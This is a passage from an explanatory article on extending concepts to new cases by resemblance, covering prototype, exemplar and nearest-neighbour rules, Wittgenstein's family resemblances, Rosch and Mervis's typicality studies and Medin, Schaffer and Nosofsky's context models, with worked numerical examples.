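# Extending a concept by similarity to its training cases, and the problem of which similarities count

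## What it means to extend a concept by resemblance

A concept such as *dog* or *chair* divides things into those it applies to and those it does not. People learn most of their concepts from a few instances and then apply them to things they have never met. A child who has heard "dog" used for a neighbour's terrier and a few animals in the park will eventually see a greyhound and have to decide whether it is a dog. A computer program that learns from labelled examples is in much the same position when it receives an input that was not among them.

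A concept's *training cases* are the instances from which a person or a system learned it (philosophers usually call them paradigm cases). Its *extension* is the set of things it applies to, including things nobody has examined yet, and to *extend* the concept is to decide whether it applies to a new case. One natural account is that learners do this by resemblance, applying the concept to whatever is most like its training cases. In *Respects for Similarity*, Medin, Goldstone and Gentner (1993) observed that most theories of categorisation in psychology assume that the chance of a thing being placed in a category depends on its similarity to what the mind has stored about that category.

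### Definition and resemblance

On the older account, learners use a definition to decide whether a concept applies to something. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Classical Theory of Concepts* describes a definition as a list of conditions that are individually necessary and jointly sufficient for being in the concept's extension, so a thing is in the extension if it meets all of them and not otherwise. The stock example is *bachelor*, with the conditions "unmarried" and "man". To decide whether a stranger is a bachelor, a learner checks those two conditions, and it doesn't matter whether he resembles the bachelors the learner already knows.

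A definition can settle cases very far from anything in the learner's experience, and the same short list of conditions explains how someone acquires the concept, how they sort things by it and what it refers to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005) traces much of the classical theory's appeal to its explaining all three at once. But hardly anyone can produce the definitions. Philosophers long took knowledge to be justified true belief, until Edmund Gettier challenged the formula in 1963, and dozens of papers since then have not produced a replacement that most philosophers accept. Definitions also don't explain some experimental results. People judge apples to be more typical fruit than plums, and are quicker to confirm that an apple is a fruit, even though both satisfy any reasonable definition of fruit equally well. None of this refutes the classical theory (good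 definitions may simply be hard to find), but it made resemblance look much more attractive.

*Similarity and rules* (Hahn and Chater, 1998) distinguishes going by a rule from going by resemblance according to how a learner matches a new item against stored knowledge. Suppose the new item is large, brown and furry, barks, and has teeth. A learner who goes by a rule has stored something like "if it barks and is furry, it is a dog". The item either meets that condition or fails it, and the condition leaves out most of the item's detail. A learner who goes by resemblance has stored past animals with their labels, each in about as much detail as the new one, and calls the new one a dog if the most similar past animal was a dog. This match can be partial, so a dog that never barks fails the rule but may still be more similar to the remembered dogs than to anything else in memory.

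Applying a rule and extending a concept by resemblance differ in how a learner uses a piece of knowledge, not in what kind of knowledge it is. Hahn and Chater give the example of knowing that monkeys like bananas. Someone who meets a new monkey can apply this knowledge strictly, as a rule, and expect the monkey to like bananas. If the same person meets a gorilla, they can apply it loosely and guess that gorillas like bananas too, because gorillas are rather like monkeys.

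Not every concept can be extended by resemblance. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry mentions *chairs that were purchased on a Wednesday*. That category has no typical member for a new chair to resemble, and the only way to tell whether a chair belongs is to find out when it was bought. The claim at issue therefore concerns the many ordinary concepts for which no such test is available.

### Respects, weights and distance

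Saying which training cases a new case is "most like" requires a way to compare them. A *respect* is a feature or dimension on which things are compared, such as shape, colour or use. A *weight* is how much a difference in one respect counts towards overall dissimilarity. The simplest way to combine the differences is a weighted distance, which is the sum of the differences between two things in each respect, each multiplied by the weight of that respect.

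d(x, y) = w₁|x₁ − y₁| + w₂|x₂ − y₂| + …

Here x₁ and y₁ are the values of the two things in the first respect, x₂ and y₂ their values in the second, and so on. For a feature that a thing either has or lacks, the difference is 0 or 1. Leaving a respect out is the same as giving it a weight of zero. Other formulas exist, but this one is enough to show where choices have to be made.

Suppose two categories, P and Q, have one training case each. P's case has size 1 and shade 5, and Q's has size 5 and shade 1. A new case with size 2 and shade 2 is a *conflict case*, because it is close to P's case in size and to Q's in shade. If w₁ is the weight of size and w₂ the weight of shade, its distance is w₁ + 3w₂ from P's case and 3w₁ + w₂ from Q's. The new case therefore goes to P if size has the greater weight and to Q if shade does, with a tie if the weights are equal. The training cases don't determine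 the weights, since one example of each category is compatible with any weighting.

Learners weight some respects above others, and the weights can change with what they know. Medin and colleagues describe an experiment by Kolstad and Baillargeon in which infants of 10 to 12 months had to generalise from particular cups to other containers. Infants with no special experience went by overall similarity, while those who had been able to see that a bottom helps to keep the contents in went by whether the container had a bottom. Which respects matter also depends on the task. A model that forms the past tense of English verbs can do well by generalising from verbs that sound alike, but would probably fail if it generalised from verbs with similar meanings. Other tasks with words depend on similarity of meaning instead.

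### Three rules for a new case

When each category has several training cases, we must also choose how to combine a new case's distances from them into one verdict, even after fixing the respects of comparison and their weights. There are three standard rules for doing this.

On the *prototype account*, a new case goes to the category whose average or most typical member is nearest to it. If m(A) and m(B) are the averages of the training cases for A and B, and d is distance, then a new case x goes to A when d(x, m(A)) < d(x, m(B)). Some versions replace the average with a list of typical features, and a new case goes to the category if it has enough of them.

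The *exemplar account* does without the average. The learner remembers individual members (a metal spoon and a wooden spoon, say, in place of some blend of the two), and a new case goes to the category whose remembered members have the greatest summed similarity to it. This needs a formula for turning distance into similarity, and a common one is exp(−d), which equals 1 when two things coincide and falls to about 0.37 at distance 1, 0.14 at distance 2 and 0.05 at distance 3. The score of category A is then

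S(x, A) = exp(−d(x, a₁)) + exp(−d(x, a₂)) + …

with one term for each remembered member a₁, a₂ and so on. Distant members add almost nothing.

The *nearest-neighbour rule* gives a new case x the label of the single training case a that it most resembles, which is the one with the smallest d(x, a).

In the example with size and shade, the three rules could not give different results, because each category had only one case, which was both its average and its nearest member. With three cases in each category, the rules can give different results even on a single line. Suppose category A has training cases at 1, 2 and 9, and category B has them at 11, 12 and 13. Position on the line is the only respect in which cases are compared, and it has a weight of 1. The average of A is 4 and the average of B is 12. The new cases to be classified are at 8.2 and 9.9.

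| Rule | New case at 8.2 | New case at 9.9 | Where the verdict changes from A to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype (distance to average) | B: 4.2 to A, 3.8 to B | B: 5.9 to A, 2.1 to B | 8 |
| Exemplar (summed similarity) | A: 0.45 for A, 0.09 for B | B: 0.41 for A, 0.50 for B | about 9.8 |
| Nearest neighbour (smallest distance) | A: 0.8 to A, 2.8 to B | A: 0.9 to A, 1.1 to B | 10 |

The case at 8.2 is close to the A case at 9, which supplies nearly all of A's exemplar score. But the prototype account puts the new case in B, because the cases at 1 and 2 pull A's average far to the left. At 9.9, the nearest training case is still the one at 9, by a small margin. But B has three members nearby, with similarities of 0.33, 0.12 and 0.05, which add up to more than the similarity of A's one close case.

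Which rule does best depends on how much weight the case at 9 deserves. Without it, all three rules would put 8.2 in B. If the case at 9 is a fluke or was mislabelled, the nearest-neighbour rule spreads the error to everything near it, and the prototype account is right to reduce its influence by averaging. If A really is a scattered category with members in odd places, the average of 4 represents none of them well, since even the closest A case is 2 away, and the other two rules do better. We can't tell from the six numbers which of these is true.

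Weights matter even when there is only one respect to compare. Suppose position gets a weight of 2 instead of 1, so that every distance doubles. The prototype and nearest-neighbour verdicts stay the same, because doubling two distances does not change which is smaller. But the exemplar scores at 9.9 become 0.17 for A and 0.13 for B, so the exemplar verdict switches to A. A larger weight makes similarity fall off faster with distance, so the closest case contributes a larger share of the total similarity. If the weight is large enough, the exemplar account gives the same answers as the nearest-neighbour rule.

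According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, psychologists long debated which of the rules people use, and now broadly accept that prototypes, remembered exemplars and small theories about how things work all play a part, sometimes for the same subject matter on different occasions.

### One verdict or several

The training cases may not determine one correct verdict on a new case, because the verdict may depend on which respects, weights and rule are chosen. Even then, not every verdict would be arbitrary. In the number line example, with position weighted at 1, all three rules put every new case below 8 in A and every new case above 10 in B. They disagree only between 8 and 10. A verdict can be safe because all the reasonable choices lead to it, or because something outside the training cases, such as the learner's senses or the purpose of the sorting, has already fixed the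 choice.

A "correct" verdict can mean either the one a given learner will in fact reach, which is a matter for psychology, or the one that is true of the concept's extension. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science distinguishes these because people misapply their own concepts. Someone may believe that arthritis can occur in muscles, but the concept still refers to a disease of the joints. A rule that perfectly predicted how people sort things would therefore not establish whether they had sorted them correctly.

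Appealing to resemblance also risks explaining nothing, because resemblance can fit any verdict. Hahn and Chater show that it can reproduce any rule exactly if two things are assigned distance 0 when the rule gives the same answer for both and distance 1 when it does not. For *bachelor*, this makes every bachelor perfectly similar to every other and equally unlike all married men. Conversely, a comparison of similarities can be stated as a rule, such as "add up the similarities and choose the larger sum". Hahn and Chater also cite a less contrived example from earlier work, a rule of thumb that counts something as a "builder" if it has at least two of three features: long legs, an angular body and spots. This is equivalent to a prototype with all three features, each with a weight of 1, and a requirement that members lie no further than 1 away.

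Their remedy is to speak of resemblance only where the learner actually compares a stored representation with a representation of the new case. Otherwise, they point out, if two similar rocks made similar splashes, the water would count as reasoning by similarity. The restriction rules out measures of similarity invented afterwards to match the verdicts, but leaves open which respects the comparison should use and how much each should count.

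In *Sept restrictions regardant la ressemblance*, the French translation of his essay "Seven Strictures on Similarity", the philosopher Nelson Goodman (2020) objected that any two things are alike in some respect, so calling them similar is uninformative unless one specifies which respects count and, if there are several, how much weight each gets. He added that once the respect is named, the word "similar" is superfluous, because saying that two things are similar in both being red is only saying that both are red. The ten cases below test this objection by examining what determined the respects and weights when people and machines extended concepts to new instances, and whether that was enough to decide if the concept applied.

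## Games: categories held together by overlapping resemblances

The best-known argument that some concepts have no definition is about games. In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein imagines a critic who complains that he has described all sorts of activities with language but never said what makes them all language. Wittgenstein admits this and answers that the activities share no single feature that makes us use the same word for them. They are instead related to one another in many different ways. He uses games to explain what he means.

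Wittgenstein asks the reader to look through actual games for a common feature, rather than assume there must be one because they share a name. Card games have a good deal in common with board games, but some features disappear and others appear, and the same happens between board games and ball games. Many games have winners and losers, but a child throwing a ball at a wall and catching it neither wins nor loses. Patience, a card game for one, has no competition between players. Skill at chess is very different from skill at tennis. Ring-a-ring-a-roses is amusing, but has little else in common with the rest. He calls these overlapping similarities "family resemblances", because similarities in build, eye colour or gait can criss-cross among the members of a family in the same way.

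The psychologists Rosch and Mervis (1975), in *Family Resemblances*, made the idea more precise. A set of things has a family-resemblance structure if each member shares at least one feature with some other member, while few or no features are common to all. A simple example is a set of four members with features AB, BC, CD and DE. Some of Wittgenstein's games also fit this pattern.

| Game | Opponents compete | Played at a table | Played alone | Uses a ball | Players move about |
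|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | yes | yes | | | |
| Patience | | yes | yes | | |
| Ball against a wall | | | yes | yes | yes |
| Tennis | yes | | | yes | yes |
| Ring-a-ring-a-roses | | | | | yes |

No feature in the table belongs to all five games, and chess and ring-a-ring-a-roses have none in common. Tennis connects them, because it shares competition with chess and movement with ring-a-ring-a-roses. Wittgenstein dismisses as playing with words the claim that all five have something in common because each has at least one of the features. He compares that claim to saying that something runs through the whole length of a thread, namely the continuous overlapping of its fibres.

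Some pairs in the table share nothing, but a group can lack a common feature even when every pair in it shares one. Goodman gives the example of three discs, one half red and half blue, one half blue and half yellow, and one half yellow and half red. Any two of them share a colour, but no colour is on all three. He was arguing against philosophers who hoped to define a quality, such as redness, as a largest possible class of things that all resemble one another. Their method would wrongly imply that the three discs share a quality.

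The discs also show that we learn little from knowing only which things resemble which. In a set of red-blue, red-yellow and red-green discs, every pair shares a colour, so the pattern of resemblances is the same as in Goodman's set, although here the shared colour is always red. A new red-white disc would resemble every disc in this set, but in Goodman's set it would resemble only two, since it shares no colour with the blue-yellow disc. The pattern of resemblances does not settle whether two out of three is enough for the new disc to belong.

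### Concepts without boundaries

Wittgenstein accepts that the concept of a game has no boundary. He says we can draw one for a special purpose, but the word was usable without it, just as people could measure in paces before anyone defined a pace as 75 centimetres. The logician Gottlob Frege had compared a concept to an area and denied that an area with vague edges was an area at all. Wittgenstein replies that it makes sense to point and tell someone "Stand roughly there". A word without a boundary can still have rules, just as tennis has rules even though none of them limits how high a player may throw the ball.

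Wittgenstein suggests that we would explain what a game is by describing some games and perhaps adding, "This and similar things are called 'games'". This explanation extends the concept by resemblance, which raises the question "similar in what way?" He answers that the teacher intends the examples to be taken in a particular way, and the learner is to go on using them in that way. He denies that the teacher must have in mind a common feature but be unable to put it into words.

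In another of Wittgenstein's examples, someone asks him to show the children a game. He teaches them to gamble with dice, and the other person objects that they didn't mean that sort of game. Wittgenstein suggests that the objection can be fair even if the person hadn't thought of dice when asking. Presumably dice are ruled out because the game was for children. Suitability for children matters because of the occasion, and someone could know a great many games without knowing that it would matter.

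### Measuring family resemblance

McGinn notes in *Against Family Resemblance* that Wittgenstein's only examples besides games are kinds of number and language itself. Rosch and Mervis looked for overlapping resemblances in six everyday categories with 20 members each, including furniture, which ranged from chairs to telephones, and weapons, which ranged from guns to screwdrivers.

Four hundred psychology students each received six nouns, one from each category, and had 90 seconds per noun to list the attributes of the thing it named. Each noun went to 20 students. Two judges then removed attributes that were obviously false, and added to each member's list any that were obviously true of it but that students had listed only for other members.

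To compute the score, Rosch and Mervis gave each attribute a weight equal to the number of members that had it, from 1 to 20, and then added up the weights of a member's attributes:

R(x) = n₁ + n₂ + …

Here n₁ is the number of members with x's first attribute, n₂ the number with its second, and so on. In the table of games, movement has a weight of 3 and every other feature a weight of 2. Tennis and throwing a ball at a wall therefore score 7, chess and patience 4, and ring-a-ring-a-roses 3.

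Other people had already rated how well each noun fitted their idea of its category. Rosch and Mervis ranked the 20 members by these typicality ratings and by family-resemblance score, then compared the two rankings. A correlation of 1 would mean the rankings were identical.

| Category | Correlation of score with typicality | Attributes common to the five most typical members | Attributes common to the five least typical members |
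|---|---|---|---|
| Furniture | 0.88 | 13 | 2 |
| Vehicle | 0.92 | 36 | 2 |
| Fruit | 0.85 | 16 | 0 |
| Weapon | 0.94 | 9 | 0 |
| Vegetable | 0.84 | 3 | 0 |
| Clothing | 0.91 | 21 | 0 |

Four categories had only one attribute that was true of all 20 members, and two had none. In three of those four, the attribute was also true of many things outside the category, as "you eat it" is for fruit. People who heard about this result from Rosch and Mervis generally still felt sure that the members had many attributes in common, even when they couldn't name one without a counterexample. This may be because people think of the best examples when they hear "vehicle", and those do have a lot in common, as the last two columns show.

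These correlations are very high, and they hardly change if each attribute is weighted by the logarithm of the number of members that have it. But the score depends on which attributes are on the list. If we add "has written rules" to the table of games and credit it to chess, patience and tennis, tennis rises from 7 to 10, while throwing a ball at a wall, which had tied with it, stays at 7. In the study, the students chose the attributes to compare by writing down what came to mind. The judges could not add any, so a common feature too abstract for anyone to list would have gone unnoticed.

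Real categories already have both the overlaps and the differences in typicality, so a correlation can't show that one produces the other. Rosch and Mervis therefore invented categories that each had six strings of letters, such as JXPHM, XPHMQ, PHMQB, HMQBL, MQBLF and QBLFS. No letter is in all six, and the two end strings have no letter in common. Scored in the same way, the two middle strings get 21, their neighbours 19 and the end strings 15. Students saw each string with its letters scrambled and learned, by being told "correct" or "wrong", to tell one category from another that used different letters.

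The students made an average of 2.8 errors on the middle strings and 5.5 on the end strings. After practice they recognised the middle strings faster (560 milliseconds against 692) and judged them more typical. In a control category, where all six strings had the same score, there were no significant differences. Here the overlap clearly came before the judgements of typicality. But the students only classified strings they had been taught, so the experiment tests how people learn and grade the training cases, not how they classify new ones.

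### Definitions and typicality

The philosopher Bernard Suits thought games have something in common. In *The Grasshopper* (1978), he defined playing a game, in brief, as the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles. A golfer wants the ball in the hole and could carry it there, but accepts rules against doing so because without them there would be no golf. Chess, tennis and patience also seem to fit the definition. *Game* is the standard example of a family-resemblance concept. *The Definition of ‘Game’* (2009) points out that if it can be defined, Wittgenstein's argument against definition in general becomes much less persuasive.

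Ring-a-ring-a-roses fits Suits's definition poorly, since the children have no goal that the rules make harder to reach. Defenders of Wittgenstein can say that Suits has drawn a boundary where there was none, which Wittgenstein allowed people to do. That defence would be weak if there were only one or two such misfits, because it would then be more natural to conclude that people sometimes use the word loosely. Even a definition that correctly identified every game might not explain how anyone learned to recognise them. People were applying "game" to new activities long before 1978, and few of them could have stated anything like Suits's conditions.

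Typicality is also weaker evidence against definitions than it first appears, because a concept can have better and worse examples and still have a sharp boundary. In *What some concepts might not be*, Armstrong, Gleitman and Gleitman (1983) found that people rate some odd numbers as better examples than others, such as 3 over 447, even though both fit the exact definition of "odd number" equally well.

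This doesn't contradict Rosch and Mervis, who expected their principle to hold whether or not a category's members had features in common. They had tested it on pictures of cars, trucks, airplanes, chairs, tables and lamps, categories whose members all share many attributes, and the correlations with typicality were still between 0.69 and 0.94. Their case against common features rests on the attribute lists, and the typicality ratings add little to it. But the odd numbers do show that it is risky to infer membership from typicality, since someone who extended "odd number" by closeness to 3 and 7 would accept 4 long before 447.

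### What overlap fails to exclude

A lawsuit has opponents, rules, a winner and a loser, and room for skill. It has more in common with tennis than ring-a-ring-a-roses does, but it isn't a game. The definition of family resemblance doesn't exclude it, because if a lawsuit were added to the table, every member would still overlap with another, and no feature would be common to all. The same is true of almost anything else, since any two things are alike in some respect. Overlap describes how the existing members of a category are related, but by itself it doesn't determine whether something new belongs.

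One way to get a test is to count resemblances to rival categories as well. Rosch and Mervis found that the more attributes a chair shared with sofas, stools or cushions, the less typical people judged it to be (a correlation of −0.67). For cars, compared with trucks, buses and motorcycles, the correlation was −0.86. They also took the control strings, which students had found equally typical, and taught them alongside a rival category that used some of the same letters. Students made 7.1 errors on the strings with the least overlap and 12.6 on those with the most, which they also judged much less typical. On this view, a lawsuit isn't a game because it has even more in common with other legal proceedings than with games.

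This works only where a category has definite rivals. When Rosch and Mervis asked people what a thing might be if it was not furniture, or not a vehicle, they got no consistent answers, so they asked which other categories each member belonged to instead. *Game* looks like a category of the same broad kind, because there is no obvious answer to what a thing might be if it is not a game, as there is with *chair*.

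### Sorting without a teacher

If people naturally group things by family resemblance, they should do so when free to sort items as they like. *A Two-stage Categorization Model of Family Resemblance Sorting* (Ahn and Medin, 1989) describes experiments in which Medin, Wattenmaker and Hampson (1987) tested this. The ten items had four features with two values each, which we can write as 0 and 1. Five of the items were 0000 and the four that differ from it in one feature, and the other five were 1111 and the four that differ from it in one feature. Sorting by overall similarity would recover these two groups.

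People hardly ever sorted them that way. They typically picked one feature and divided the items by it. Someone who sorts by the first feature puts 0111 with 0000, which it matches in only that feature, and separates it from 1111, which it matches in the other three.

Ahn and Medin proposed that people first look for one feature that divides the items, and consider overall similarity only for items that this feature leaves unplaced. They drew cartoon starfish that differed in size, number of arms, colour and type of line, with three values for each feature, and asked 60 students to sort ten of them into two groups. In one set, every exception to the general pattern had a middle value, so a student who separated small starfish from large ones still had two medium ones to place. Eleven of the 20 students who sorted this set produced family-resemblance groups, and the rest sorted by one feature.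 In another set, some of the exceptions had the opposite extreme value, and all 20 students who sorted it used one feature. When Ahn and Medin gave the set with middle values to other students and required two groups of equal size, everyone produced family-resemblance groups.

The same materials can give either kind of category, depending on the instructions. This is less damaging to Wittgenstein than it may look, because children don't invent the category *game*. They learn it from people who already use the word and correct them. The students learned the letter strings in much the same way, and they did learn categories in which no letter was common to all. Ahn and Medin suggest that family-resemblance categories may be a compromise between our preference for simple structure and the untidiness of the examples we meet. But the sorting results make it doubtful that a learner who saw a few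 examples of games would conclude, without help, that games are grouped by overall similarity. A child who has seen only chess and tennis might well decide that games are contests, and would have to be told that ring-a-ring-a-roses is a game too.

### New games

Suppose someone invents a card game in which players bid for tricks and the lowest score wins. It resembles familiar card games in almost every respect, so it hardly matters which respects we compare or how we weight them. We can tell that it is a game without defining the word or deciding where the category ends. The experiment in *Natural categories* (1978) suggests that people find such cases easy. Thirty students judged whether each of 540 things belonged to a given category, and did so again in a second session. They agreed with one another, and with their own earlier answers, about clear cases, for example that chairs are furniture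 and cucumbers are not. They disagreed with one another about things in between, such as bookends, and often changed their minds.

A share-trading app that awards points and ranks its users resembles games in its scores and competition, and banking in its handling of people's savings. A gambling regulator and a parent planning a birthday party might reasonably draw the boundary of "game" in different places, and Wittgenstein would let each of them draw it for their own purpose. Neither could have worked out that boundary from the games that were used to teach them the word.

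## Nine training figures: testing prototypes against remembered examples

Rosch and Mervis found that people learn the central members of a category most easily. On the prototype account, this is because those members are close to the category's average, while on the exemplar account it is because they resemble more of the other members. The two accounts make the same predictions for most categories, so a test needs a category in which the member closest to the average isn't the one that resembles the most other members.

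Medin and Schaffer's *Context Theory of Classification Learning* (1978) uses two categories of figures. Each figure has four features, and each feature has two possible values. If 1 stands for red, triangle, large and single, and 0 for green, circle, small and double, then 1110 is a pair of large red triangles and 1010 is a pair of large red circles. Category A has five training cases: 1110, 1010, 1011, 1101 and 0111. Category B has four: 1100, 0110, 0001 and 0000. Psychologists call this the 5-4 structure. For every feature, most of the A figures have a 1 and at least half of the B figures have a 0, but no value is shared by all members of either category.

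### Opposite predictions for two figures

The most important figures are 1110 and 1010, which both belong to A and differ only in the second feature. The average of A is (0.8, 0.6, 0.8, 0.6) and the average of B is (0.25, 0.5, 0.25, 0.25). If every feature has a weight of 1, 1110 is 1.4 from A's average and 1010 is 1.6 from it, while both are 2.25 from B's. On the prototype account, 1110 should therefore be easier. Changing the weights can't reverse this prediction, because A's average for the second feature is closer to 1 than to 0 and B's is exactly halfway. The two figures would be equally easy only for a learner who ignored the second feature.

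Medin and Schaffer's *context model* is an exemplar account. It compares a figure with each remembered figure, feature by feature. Each match counts as 1 and each mismatch as a smaller number, and the similarity of the two figures is the product of these four numbers. If every mismatch counts as 0.3, two figures that differ in one feature have a similarity of 0.3, and two that differ in two features have a similarity of 0.09. The chance of answering A is the figure's total similarity to the A figures divided by its total similarity to all nine.

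| Remembered figure | Category | Mismatches with 1110 | Similarity to 1110 | Mismatches with 1010 | Similarity to 1010 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1110 | A | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.3 |
| 1010 | A | 1 | 0.3 | 0 | 1 |
| 1011 | A | 2 | 0.09 | 1 | 0.3 |
| 1101 | A | 2 | 0.09 | 3 | 0.027 |
| 0111 | A | 2 | 0.09 | 3 | 0.027 |
| 1100 | B | 1 | 0.3 | 2 | 0.09 |
| 0110 | B | 1 | 0.3 | 2 | 0.09 |
| 0001 | B | 4 | 0.008 | 3 | 0.027 |
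| 0000 | B | 3 | 0.027 | 2 | 0.09 |

For 1110, the similarities add up to 1.57 for A and 0.635 for B, so the chance of answering A is 1.57/2.205, or about 0.71. For 1010, they add up to 1.654 and 0.297, which gives about 0.85. The two figures have nearly the same support from A, but 1110 is harder because two B figures are only one mismatch away from it, while no B figure is that close to 1010.

This prediction is less secure than the prototype account's, because some choices of factor would reverse it. For a learner who noticed only the second feature, 1110 would match three A figures and two B figures, and 1010 would match two of each. The context model would then give them chances of 0.6 and 0.5 of being classified as A. But Medin and Schaffer point out that the prediction holds for a wide range of factors, and that the ones that reverse it would show up elsewhere in the results.

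Multiplication favours close neighbours over middling ones. Two remembered figures that are one and three mismatches away contribute 0.327 between them, while two that are each two mismatches away contribute only 0.18, although the average distance is the same. With multiplication, one mismatch can also outweigh matches in every other respect, which is hard to achieve by adding resemblances. Medin and Schaffer's example is a mannequin, which looks like a human being in many ways but which nobody takes for one. If the factor for being inanimate is close to 0, the product is close to 0 however good the other matches are.

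### What the learners did

Medin and Schaffer showed the nine figures to 32 volunteers, one at a time, and told them after each answer whether they were right. Training stopped when someone got through all nine without an error, or after 16 rounds. People made more errors on 1110 (4.9 on average) than on 1010 (3.3), as the context model predicted, and the difference was statistically significant. In a later test without feedback, they put 1110 in category A 78% of the time and 1010 88% of the time. However, their ratings, which combined their answers with how confident they were, did not differ reliably between the two figures.

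A second version used schematic faces that differed in eye height, eye separation, nose length and mouth height. It was much harder, and only 14 of the 32 volunteers completed an errorless round within 32 rounds. Volunteers again made fewer errors on 1010 on average (4.2 against 5.5), but the difference was significant only among the 14 who finished. All 14 also responded faster to 1010 in a later speed test. This is decent evidence about people who master the task, but they may be the people most inclined to memorise.

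The test without feedback also included the seven figures that people had not seen in training. One was 1111, which has A's more common value for every feature. People put it in A 94% of the time, more often than any A figure they had studied, and none of them recognised it as new. A prototype would explain this result, but the context model also predicts it, so it doesn't show that people computed an average. The figure 1111 is one mismatch away from four of the five A figures and at least two away from every B figure. With a factor of 0.3, its chance of an A answer is about 0.86, slightly above the chance for 1010, which the learner has in memory.

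Another of Medin and Schaffer's experiments is more informative about extending a concept than the errors on 1110 and 1010, because it tested figures that people hadn't been taught. Category A had the figures 1111, 1010 and 0101, and category B had 0000, 1011 and 0100. The new figure 0111 is as close to A's average as the new figure 1000 is to B's, so the prototype account predicts that people will put 0111 in A as readily as they put 1000 in B. But 0111 has two close neighbours, both in A, while 1000 has one in each category. With a factor of 0.3, the context model gives a 75% chance of A for 0111 and a 58% chance of B for 1000. People's ratings differed in the direction the context model predicted, for this pair and for two others like it. The difference remained when Medin and Schaffer laid the six training cards on the table and asked which group each new card went with, so poor memory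 for the training cases can't explain it.

A defender of prototypes can object that these were not proper categories. The B figure 1011 has more in common with A's average than with B's, and no set of weights would classify all six training cases correctly. Partly because of this objection, Medin and Schaffer went on to the 5-4 structure, in which suitable weights do separate the categories. They also noted that no evidence showed natural categories are always separable in this way.

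### The Generalized Context Model

The context model treats features as either matching or not. In *Attention, Similarity, and the Identification-Categorization Relationship* (1986), the psychologist Robert Nosofsky extended it to features that vary by degree. His *Generalized Context Model* uses four steps to calculate the chance that someone will put a new case x in category A.

It first measures the distance from x to each remembered case a:

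d(x, a) = c(w₁|x₁ − a₁| + w₂|x₂ − a₂| + …)

The weights w₁, w₂ and so on add up to 1, so giving more to one respect means taking some from another. Nosofsky interprets them as shares of the learner's attention. The number c describes how sharply the learner tells things apart in general. (A variant uses straight-line distance instead of adding up the differences.)

The model then uses the exemplar account's usual formula. It converts each distance d into a similarity, exp(−d), and sums these over the remembered members of each category to get the scores S(A) and S(B).

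The last step turns the two sums into a probability:

P(A) = b(A)S(A) / (b(A)S(A) + b(B)S(B))

The terms b(A) and b(B) allow for a general preference for one answer, and they cancel out if there is none. The rule also allows for people who give different answers to the same figure, which they would never do if they always chose the category with the larger sum.

With two-valued features, the model reduces to the context model, because the exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials. If c is 4.8 and each of the four features has a weight of 0.25, one mismatch gives a similarity of exp(−1.2), or about 0.3, and two give about 0.09.

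Nosofsky's 1986 results were fitted better by a different curve, exp(−d²), which stays nearly flat for very small distances. According to a later comment by Nosofsky, the psychologist Roger Shepard suggested that the stimuli were so easy to confuse that the curve may have reflected noise in perception and memory rather than people's willingness to treat clearly different things alike. For stimuli that people can easily tell apart, psychologists usually prefer the plain exponential, which Shepard also defended on more general grounds (discussed later, in the case of green emeralds).

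### Where the weights come from

The training cases constrain the weights surprisingly little. An example is the new figure 0101 in the 5-4 structure, with c kept at 4.8.

| Weights of the four features | Chance of answering A for 0101 |
|---|---|
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 54% |
| 0.4, 0.1, 0.4, 0.1 | 22% |
| 0.1, 0.4, 0.1, 0.4 | 80% |

All three sets of weights favour the correct category for each of the nine training figures, though the third does so only narrowly for 1110. Someone could therefore learn the categories with any of them, and the choice would show only in how they classified a conflict case like 0101.

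People's answers to this figure did vary. They put 0101 in A half the time with the coloured shapes, but only 27% of the time with the faces. To explain such differences, Medin and Schaffer used a computer program to find the mismatch factors that brought the context model's predictions closest to people's answers. For the shapes, all four factors were between 0.14 and 0.18. For the faces, they were 0 for eye height, 0.2 for eye separation, 0.1 for nose length and 0.4 for mouth height. A smaller factor means that a mismatch counts for more, so with the faces people were relying mainly on eye height and nose length, the first and third features, as in the second row of the table.

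Inferring the factors from the answers they are supposed to explain is less circular than it may seem, because the same four factors had to account for the answers to all 16 faces. The average gap between prediction and result was under 4 percentage points, and the largest was 9. Four adjustable numbers could not have matched just any 16 results so closely. A more serious problem is that each factor combines how much attention people paid to a feature with how different its two values looked. The two eye heights may simply have been easier to tell apart than the two mouth heights.

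Nosofsky's method separates them by having people do two tasks with the same stimuli. The 1986 experiments used 16 semicircles, in four sizes, each with a line drawn from the centre at one of four angles. Two people first learned to identify each semicircle individually. Nosofsky used multidimensional scaling to turn their mistakes into a map, placing semicircles that they often confused close together, since these must have looked alike. The same two people then sorted the semicircles into two categories, in several ways. To fit the model to the sorting, Nosofsky kept the positions from the map and adjusted only a few other numbers, including the weights.

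The weights changed with the categories. When one dimension was enough to sort the semicircles, it got most of the weight, and when people needed both, the weights were more even. Suppose c is 4 and two semicircles differ by one unit in angle alone. With equal weights, their similarity is exp(−2), or 0.14. If size gets 0.9 of the weight, their similarity rises to exp(−0.4), or 0.67, while the similarity of two semicircles that differ by one unit in size alone falls to 0.03. Nosofsky found some support for the idea that people divide their attention in the way that makes their sorting most accurate. In *Further tests of an exemplar-similarity approach to relating identification and categorization*, he again built a map from people's confusions among 16 stimuli and used it to predict how people sorted them in four tasks. The predictions were accurate only if the weights could differ from task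 to task.

This partly answers Goodman's demand that we say which respects count and how much. The experimenter chose the dimensions, and feedback taught people how to divide their attention between them. But feedback can correct a weighting only if that weighting produces errors. In the 5-4 structure, very different weightings produce the right answers in training, so something else must determine how people classify 0101, such as which differences stand out in the pictures.

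### The dispute over thirty data sets

The 5-4 structure became a standard test, and exemplar models did so well on it that many psychologists gave up on prototypes. Smith and Minda (2000), in *Thirty Categorization Results in Search of a Model*, argued that this shift relied too heavily on one structure. They reanalysed 30 sets of results from eight articles published over 20 years.

Their main complaint was that the structure encourages people to memorise. It has only nine training cases, members of the same category don't resemble one another much, and people find the categories hard to learn. For example, if we leave out a learner's memory of 1110, its remaining similarities are 0.57 for A and 0.635 for B, so the context model would narrowly put it in B, the wrong category. A learner has little to gain from generalising from such misleading neighbours, and may do better to memorise 1110.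 People might behave quite differently with a large category whose members resemble one another.

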